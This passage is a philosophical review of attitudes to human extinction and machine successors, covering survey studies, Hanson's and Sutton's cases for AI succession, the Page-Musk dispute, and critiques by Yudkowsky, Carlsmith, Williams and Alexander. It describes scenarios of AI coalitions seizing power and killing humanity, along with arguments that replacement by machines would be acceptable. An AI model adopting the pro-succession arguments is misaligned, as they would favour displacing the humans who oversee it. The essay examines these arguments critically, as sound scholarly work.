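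These are questions about values, but the answers also depend on a forecast. Let N be the number of people alive and r the chance that humanity recovers after losing 80 per cent of them. Let F be the value of humanity's future, expressed as the number of present deaths that would be equally bad. Then:

difference between A and B = 0.8N + (1 − r)F

difference between B and C = 0.2N + rF

The second difference is greater only if (2r − 1)F > 0.6N. If recovery is certain, this means that losing the future must be worse than about 4.6 billion deaths, given the 2019 population. A person could value the future at four billion lives and still give the majority answer. If she thinks the chance of recovery is 50% or less, the second difference can never be greater, however much she values the future. The plain version did not mention recovery, so some people may have changed their answer in the later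 versions because they learned that humanity could recover, not because they had been neglecting its future.

Schubert and colleagues instead thought that people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths, which are nearly as numerous in B as in C. They expected this feeling to be weaker for zebras, and the zebra result fits. But they inferred the feeling from the answers and didn't report measuring it. Alternatively, people may be used to thinking of zebras as a species to conserve and of humans as individuals.

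If their explanation is right, attachment to humans affects judgements about extinction in two opposite ways. Sympathy for the people who die makes extinction seem little worse than a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, while concern for humanity as a continuing whole makes it seem far worse. Yudkowsky had complained that people feel too little about extinction, but here strong feeling for its victims seems to keep people from judging it far worse than the smaller catastrophe, as he, Bostrom and Parfit would.

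In the British and American samples, people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures resistance to the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues thought that careful thinking might lead people to this view, but called the finding only suggestive. The participants in the last column of the table came from an effective altruism newsletter and from social media groups about existential risk, and had probably already met Parfit's argument, so their results don't show that people who think hardest agree with him.

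### Likelihood, badness and priority

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) partly replicated the 2019 study in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Their main studies repeated the simple question about badness but not the comparison of three outcomes. They asked whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. In three samples, two American and one Chinese, 66 to 70 per cent said bad, 7 to 9 per cent said good, and the rest said neither. The share who said bad is lower than the 78 per cent in 2019, perhaps because the 2019 participants could choose only between "bad" and "not bad".

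Roughly a third of people don't call human extinction bad when given other possible answers. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's anecdote, though the percentages don't show whether these people were calm, misanthropic or thinking of old age on a dying planet.

Coleman and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction within about a century. The median estimate was 5 per cent in both American samples and 15 per cent in the Chinese one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The American median is close to the 6 per cent found in a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk.

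Answers about priorities depended a good deal on how the question was worded. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in ...". When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority, the first sample gave a median answer of 30 per cent, which is an expected 2.4 billion deaths in a world of eight billion people.

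Two experiments tested ways to change these priorities. In the first, 1,000 Americans named the probability of human extinction at which preventing it should become society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a disaster threatening a city of one million people. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but made no significant difference to how participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and ordinary problems such as health care.

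In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. This didn't change their thresholds or their priorities either. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent, although the lesson was meant to teach them how to use such estimates.

The two control groups answered much the same question two months apart, but they averaged +0.54 and −0.68 on a scale from −3 (prioritizing ordinary problems) to +3 (prioritizing preventing extinction). Something in the samples or the questionnaires must have moved the answers more than either experiment did. This counts against what Coleman and colleagues suggested, that people's priorities might be relatively fixed.

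Neither team asked people to compare an empty world with one full of thriving machines. Schubert and colleagues came closest to excluding successors. In the version with the very good future, they told participants that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Coleman and colleagues defined extinction in one study as a future in which "no human being will ever live anymore", which includes both worlds. Most of their participants imagined a catastrophe with much suffering, although on average they still considered a painless extinction bad. Their answers are therefore poor evidence about the gentle succession that Moravec's admirers had in mind.

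The reasons people gave are more informative. They rated three most highly, which were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Machines that carried on human science and art might address the first concern. They would address the second only if "future generations" can include machines, and they would not address the third if they had killed everyone. To test whether people are prejudiced against machines, researchers would have to describe successors who are equally happy and equally attached to human culture, and who differ only in what they are made of.

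### What an effect of feeling can show

If sympathy for victims does make people less likely to find extinction uniquely bad, a follower of Parfit can say that sympathy keeps them from considering the future lives that would be lost. An opponent can say that people judge correctly when the victims are human, and give too little weight to individual zebras because they feel distant from them. Both accounts predict the same percentages, so deciding between them requires an argument about whether the loss of future lives is as bad as the death of people who already exist.

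Describing a very good future to participants raises the same difficulty. The description may have corrected an oversight, or it may have made one consideration so vivid that people forgot the others. Schubert and colleagues wrote that the answers to the plain version didn't necessarily reflect people's considered views, and they made their policy recommendations conditional on extinction being uniquely bad.

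In his chapter, Yudkowsky similarly warned that every true idea a person finds uncomfortable will resemble at least one psychological error. He told readers to refute their opponents' factual mistakes before explaining what caused them: "do not let the argument become about psychology". Only astronomy and the historical record, for example, can show how often asteroids hit the Earth, even if critics call a novel about an asteroid strike hysterical. His advice works well for forecasts but is harder to follow in a dispute about values, where two people may agree on every fact. A few pages later, he didn't quite follow it himself when he diagnosed people who discuss extinction calmly.

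Experiments can still help people discover that their answers depend on something they themselves consider irrelevant. A man who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds can look at the questionnaire about 200,000. If he then wants to change his offer, the number he first saw influenced him more or less than he thinks it should have. Researchers could likewise show participants the three outcomes both with and without the reminder, and ask which answer they stand by. The experiment with the city did something similar by presenting a smaller disaster alongside extinction. People lowered their thresholds, but they didn't move money away from hospitals and schools. They may have failed to draw the obvious conclusion, or they may have thought it over and decided that hospitals and schools should come first.

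## Hanson, Page and others: fear of machine successors as prejudice

In October 2009 Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropians list, asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they would want in future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all his human privileges. Hanson winced, and concluded that feeling against robots was even stronger than against immigrants.

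Hanson's second question changes what a person is made of and tries to keep everything else the same, much like the comparison that the extinction surveys left out. But the students may not have accepted that the robot would still be Hanson, which would give them a reason for their answer other than the robot being made of metal. Hanson has since argued that much of the fear of machine successors is prejudice. Yudkowsky, who once shared a blog with him, replies that he has nothing against strange minds, but that the ones people are likely to build would leave nothing of value.

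### Shared values or shared laws

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected many organisations to improve many AIs gradually. Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a sudden takeoff.

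In January 2009, Yudkowsky claimed in *Value is Fragile* that the future after a takeoff "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless its goals reliably inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. His main example is boredom. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might lack only the idea that feelings should be about something real, and feel that it had helped a friend without helping anybody. A third might make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky wasn't sure such a mind was possible.

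Whether value is fragile in this sense depends on how its parts combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and a machine creates a future that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. That future is worth 0.9 if we average the scores, but nothing if we multiply them. Multiplying also magnifies small errors, since ten scores of 0.9 give about 0.35. Many people would probably say that a future without consciousness is worthless, but that one without humour is only somewhat worse. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one ingredient is essential in the way consciousness is, but he didn't claim that all of them are.

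Yudkowsky also answered an imaginary critic who doesn't want to bind the galaxy to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". He said he'd be glad of a galaxy full of beings who looked nothing like him and whose lives he could never understand. But he thought giving up control of the future wouldn't produce one, because most possible minds have no wish for variety. A machine whose only goal is paperclips would make only paperclips. The wish for a strange and wonderful future exists in human brains, he argued, so people have to act on it for it to come true. In his view, people who try to be cosmopolitan give up the values that look obviously human and keep the rest without noticing.

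Hanson wrote underneath that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that people find their evolution fortunate because they judge it by the values it gave them. He accepted that a machine could be just as pleased with whatever made it love paperclips. In 1998 he had demanded a morality that any mind could derive from a blank slate, but by 2009 he was content to judge the future by human standards because he had no others.

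Hanson set out his alternative in "Prefer Law to Values", which the writer Richard Hanania lists among Hanson's main pieces on AI in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Hanson compared the arrival of robots to choosing a country to live in. A sensible emigrant looks for friends, good prices and protection from theft, rather than for a nation of short and sickly people or one whose citizens give particular answers to surveys about values. He argued that once robots far surpass people, humans will be more like pensioners choosing somewhere to retire. They will have few skills to sell, but if the robots respect property, human savings should buy a comfortable place to watch from.

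Commenters asked what would stop the robots from killing everyone. The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson quoted an essay he had written in 1994. He had argued that short people could band together tonight and kill all the tall ones, but don't because they know that blond people might be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. Machines might have a similar reason to leave human property alone, since an AI that expects newer models to overtake it has an interest in laws that protect the obsolete.

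But the machines could write a law that protects old machines and leaves humans out, as slave-owning societies protected the owners' property. The 1994 essay also conceded that violence is more common between peoples who live apart and differ in culture, and machines that think a million times faster than people might have few human friends. For someone who shares Yudkowsky's worry, law is only a partial answer, because the retired humans could be safe while machines filled the rest of the universe with paperclips.

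### Hostility to one's own descendants

The argument reached a wider public after ChatGPT was released. In spring 2023 thousands of people signed a petition for a six-month pause in some AI research, and Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown. That April, Hanson replied in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that people were "othering" AIs, or treating them with suspicion and hostility for being different. He attributed this partly to prejudice, since some people "recoil from the very idea of a metal mind", and partly to fear of change.

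Hanson also had reasons for calm that don't depend on calling the fear prejudice. Competing organisations would supply the AIs, test them constantly, and bear most of the losses from mistakes. He admitted that if AIs suddenly took most jobs, people who owned no share of the new economy might starve, and he suggested insurance against this. He also admitted that a coalition of AIs might seize everything and kill most humans, but human coalitions could do the same, and he thought fear of punishment restrains them more than kindness does. He advised against enslaving AIs because they would be so easy to copy that their wages would stay near subsistence, which would make owning them worth little, and because slaves may revolt.

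A reader who thinks those deterrents would fail once machines hold most of the power disagrees with Hanson's economics, and calling that reader prejudiced doesn't answer the objection.

Hanson's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023) borrowed Moravec's phrase and gave it an evolutionary argument. He used "genes" to mean whatever parts of people shape the behaviour of their successors, and said that most such genes have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. He argued that AIs that learn laughter, friendship and law from humans will pass these on, so they are "literally our descendants". He called fighting them because they are strange "a huge evolutionary mistake", and compared it to forbidding anyone to leave the Earth because people in space would one day outnumber those at home.

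People who use contraception also make an evolutionary mistake, and few of them mind. The fact that natural selection favors something doesn't mean anyone ought to want it. Hanson's definition of a descendant also seems too broad, because it would include a conqueror who learned his victims' songs. His comparison with space is his weakest argument, because he allowed that some hostility might make sense for people whose own descendants would do badly in space, and with AI that could be almost everybody who has children.

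His better argument concerns the descendants humans will have anyway. Cultures have changed enormously over the past hundred thousand years, roughly in step with technology, and he expects the pace to increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, people would live through a thousand years' worth of change in twenty years. Their great-grandchildren might have values that would appal them, even if nobody built another AI. He asked why people dread strange machines and not strange humans. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, called him "our Nietzsche" after hearing him discuss AI as part of this larger question about changing values.

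In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed Hanson's charge of prejudice. On this argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder everyone and to want worthless things. Hanson denies both, and if he is right, the remaining fear must be partiality. Carlsmith thought Hanson had moved too quickly from machines that fit into the human economy to machines with roughly human values. Fearing someone for being different isn't prejudice if the difference is that they like murder. Carlsmith also observed that people as worried as Yudkowsky generally care about happy digital minds and don't mind that they run on silicon.

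But Carlsmith accepted Hanson's uncomfortable point that if human values really would drift until the future looked worthless to people now, those who care about the future have a reason to control their own descendants as well as their machines. Hanson reminded such people that they are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values for good. Carlsmith replied that almost any creature is glad of whatever gave it its values, even one devoted to causing suffering. He preferred to ask whether the Greeks would approve of today's values after reflection. Aristotle might, if somebody could explain to him why slavery is wrong. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he doesn't think reflection caused most of the change in values.

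Hanson restated his case when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. They argue that engineers can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want later, just as nobody could have predicted from human evolution that people would like ice cream or sucralose. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objected that this would "prove way too much", because it would be a reason to condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. He also thought joy was probably common among minds.

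In passages that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mechanical mind could feel joy "if we carefully crafted it to have that ability". They are therefore predicting what careless engineers will make, not objecting to mechanical minds as such. A commenter added that random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, while changes by someone who understands engines may not. Parents who love fun and raise children with similar brains are more like the engineer who understands engines. Hanson thinks human desires are too pliable for a similar brain to make much difference. Readers can still follow the grief in Homer, which suggests that similar brains make some difference, though nobody has yet seen a culture change at fifty times the present rate.

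### What Larry Page said to Elon Musk

Hanson made his accusation in essays, while Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly made the same one to Elon Musk in person. *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that the two friends argued at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015 about whether AI would raise humanity up or destroy it. Page called Musk a "specieist", which Musk later said was "the last straw".

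Others have told the story differently. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk debate, described Page's view in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay about the passage. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson told the story in *Time*, in *The control key* (2023), and Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* repeats the date from Isaacson's book. Musk gave his own version in an interview reported by Fortune (2023), and another in court in April 2026, while suing OpenAI. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) and Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* report what he said in court.

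| Account | Time and place | Page's reported view |
|---|---|---|
| Slashdot, on Tegmark's book | "a 2017 conversation" | Digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution" |
| *The control key* | Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, 2013 | Machines that surpass humans would be the next stage of evolution |
| Fortune, quoting Musk | During talks at Page's house, undated | Musk was a speciesist "for being pro-human" |
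| Metz and colleagues | Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, July 2015 | People will merge with machines, and the best of many competing intelligences will win |
| Roytburg and Dawn, on Musk's testimony | A meeting in 2015 | Human extinction would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives" |

The 2017 date is almost certainly a mix-up with the year the book was published, since the men had fallen out by then according to every other account. It is harder to choose between 2013 and 2015. The *Times* reporters interviewed two people who had been at the 2015 party, so their account is the best supported. But Isaacson describes many late-night talks, so Page may have used the word more than once.

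Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. That explanation fits much better if they quarreled in the summer of 2015 than if they did two years earlier, because Musk helped found OpenAI in late 2015. Even so, the *Times* attributes a second motive to him, anger at losing DeepMind, an AI company he had invested in and that Google had bought.

The harshest remark attributed to Page, that extinction would be fine, comes from testimony Musk gave more than ten years later, in a lawsuit where he had much to gain by looking like humanity's defender. Page has apparently never given his own version in public. In the *Times* account, he expects people to merge with machines, a much milder prospect, and says that the best intelligence will win. "Best" could mean the most admirable or merely the one that beats the others, and someone who assumes these are the same has no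 reason to ask what the winner is like.

### Singer and Williams on the word

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it widely known in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Racism and sexism are wrong because they give some people's interests less weight merely for belonging to a group.
2. A species is also just a biological group.
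3. No ability, such as reason or language, belongs to every human and to no other animal, since babies and some disabled people lack these too.
4. So an animal's pain counts as much as an equal pain in a human.

Singer thinks it may be worse to kill a being that has plans for its future, whatever its species, so he doesn't conclude that all lives are equally valuable.

Bernard Williams defended attachment to humanity in "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, three years after his death. He denied that people who put humans first must believe that humans matter most to the universe. He argued that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it, and people can only ask what is important to them. He also rejected the comparison with racism. Racists, he thought, usually invent reasons about ability or character, because "he's white" doesn't sound like a reason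 even to them. But people openly accept "she's a human being" as a reason, and it explains much of what they do for strangers.

Williams then imagined fair-minded, far-sighted and kind aliens who come to know humanity well and decide that they must remove it before this part of the universe can improve. He thought the only question left at that point was which side a person is on. Musk told his interviewer that he had answered Page with nearly the same question, "what team are you on Larry?"

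Singer replied that people ask which side you are on in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to brand anyone who doubts the cause a traitor. He was right that loyalty can't justify everything done in its name. But the humans Williams describes are defending their lives, and refusing to die for a better universe doesn't mean claiming a right to exploit others. Bostrom had made a similar point in 1998, when he said he would not vote for his own martyrdom.

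Williams's defence of loyalty to humans is less help in deciding who counts as human. An uploaded extropian would remember a human childhood but have no human body. Hanson sees emulations of human brains as far more human than other AIs, and if he is right, loyalty to humans might include them. A biologist could just as well limit it to members of the species. Williams relied on a concept of a human being that people already share, and nobody has had to apply it to uploads yet.

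### Machines that may feel nothing

For Singer, a being that can't suffer or enjoy anything has no interests, so kicking a stone along a road does it no harm. If the machines feel nothing, a person who prefers humans to them isn't a speciesist, because she isn't discounting anyone's interests. Page's insult was fair only if he and Musk were talking about conscious machines whose interests Musk would have discounted.

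Conscious machines would change this, though not enough to justify replacing people. Singer's principle would then require giving a machine's pain the same weight as an equal human pain. It doesn't oblige anyone to create such machines.

Williams's loyalty to humanity doesn't depend on the answer, since the aliens he imagines are conscious and admirable and he still takes the human side. That loyalty would justify resisting machines that came to remove people, but not tormenting machines that can suffer, because the humans he had in mind also care about suffering in other creatures.

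Nobody can yet say with confidence which machines would be conscious. Suppose that ten billion machines replace humanity, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that minds of their design are conscious. The expected number of conscious successors is a billion. But because the machines all share one design, either all of them would be conscious or none would, and none is nine times as likely. Someone with no preference for biological beings could reasonably prefer eight billion humans, who are certainly conscious.

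### Sutton's case for succession and Alexander's conditions

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is probably the most eminent scientist to argue for machine successors. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he quoted Moravec's advice to bow out. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he thinks succession is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no government or common view that could prevent it, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He allows that the successors may include enhanced humans.

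The last step is less certain than it sounds. The most intelligent humans don't rule the others, and a commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that they don't even think of themselves as a group. Even if all four steps hold, they give no reason to welcome humanity's defeat. Sutton seems to know this, because he gives a separate reason for welcoming it. He sees the shift from living things that copy themselves to things designed by minds as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, and says people can choose whether to be proud of such offspring or horrified by them. Someone who admires this shift as much as he does could still want to know whether the offspring will enjoy their lives, and whether they will let existing humans live out their own.

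The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked for this in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He was answering Page and the effective accelerationists, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible and whose website professed "no affinity for biological humans". He had thought their values and his were irreconcilable, until he noticed he could tell stories that would put him on either side. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly and make art that people couldn't follow. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone, erases human history and turns the stars into paperclips.

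Alexander listed what he would want to know about a successor:

- **Consciousness.** He felt that its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss.
- **Individuals.** He would more willingly give way to many distinct beings than to a single hive mind.
- **Art and curiosity.** Any machine will study physics if it's useful, but music may be an accident of the human brain.

He didn't think people could avoid the problem by merging with machines, as Page and Minsky had hoped. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expected any similar period for AI in general to end before surgeons could connect a brain to an AI.

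Alexander still felt some resistance to a successor that met all his conditions. He tested this by imagining a fleet of conscious aliens, more advanced than humans, on their way to kill everyone and take the Earth. He bet that even Page would fight them, and asked whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out his people was a racist. Williams had appealed to loyalty, but Alexander appealed to rights, arguing that the invaders have no right to kill, however superior they are, and that if they want to, they are "not as superior to us as they think". He would be most willing to accept machines that didn't replace people by force.

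His answer has an advantage over loyalty because it would protect conscious machines from people as well as people from machines. It gives less guidance if nobody uses force and humans slowly die out, and Alexander left open whether the future should be human in that case. He was surer that successors worth having won't appear by default, and that making them takes the same work as making an AI that people could trust with that decision. He and Sutton disagree more about how likely people are to get a good outcome without trying than about what would be good.

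### Four extropians in January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians list, debated the future of AI online. Vita-More, a designer, had led the Extropy Institute in its later years. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the event from the viewpoint of an avowed transhumanist who sides against Yudkowsky.

More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, saying that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help prevent it. This is close to his institute's reply to Bill Joy in 2000. By 2026, though, his emphasis had shifted a little from the posthumans he had looked forward to in his Extropian Principles to the people alive now.

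Yudkowsky's views have changed the most. He told the others that superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone, because nobody can inspect the inner workings of the models, and he called his own Friendly AI project a failure. He once gave the daily death toll as a reason for the Singularity, and More now uses that argument against him. In 1998 Yudkowsky also thought no group could police everyone, but he now wants the United States and China to do so under a treaty that would let them bomb data centres in countries that refuse to comply. He said he would count humanity's survival as a success even if it took a conventional war.

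Sandberg and Yudkowsky both thought they might have invented the paperclip maximiser, the example that Bostrom later made famous. Mindplex credits most of the other replies to Yudkowsky only to "other participants". They proposed layering several imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up, and building a "technological immune system" of vaccines and defensive AIs. Such defences would suit the situation Sandberg described on the old list, in which rivals are usually close behind whoever has a new technology. They would be of little use against a machine already far ahead of every rival, which is the case Yudkowsky fears.

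Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, but "We're not aligned." The reviewer took this as a reason to tolerate some disagreement between humans and machines too. But the four people's disagreement is tolerable because none of them could kill the other three and take over the world.

In an interview shown before the debate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people will come to treat AIs as conscious whether or not science proves that they are. The reviewer found this encouraging, and already says thank you and goodbye to his AI friends to get into the habit of thinking of them as "mind children". His politeness does no harm if he's wrong, but people used to thinking this way would find it easier to hand the world over to machines, perhaps without ever finding out whether the machines feel anything.
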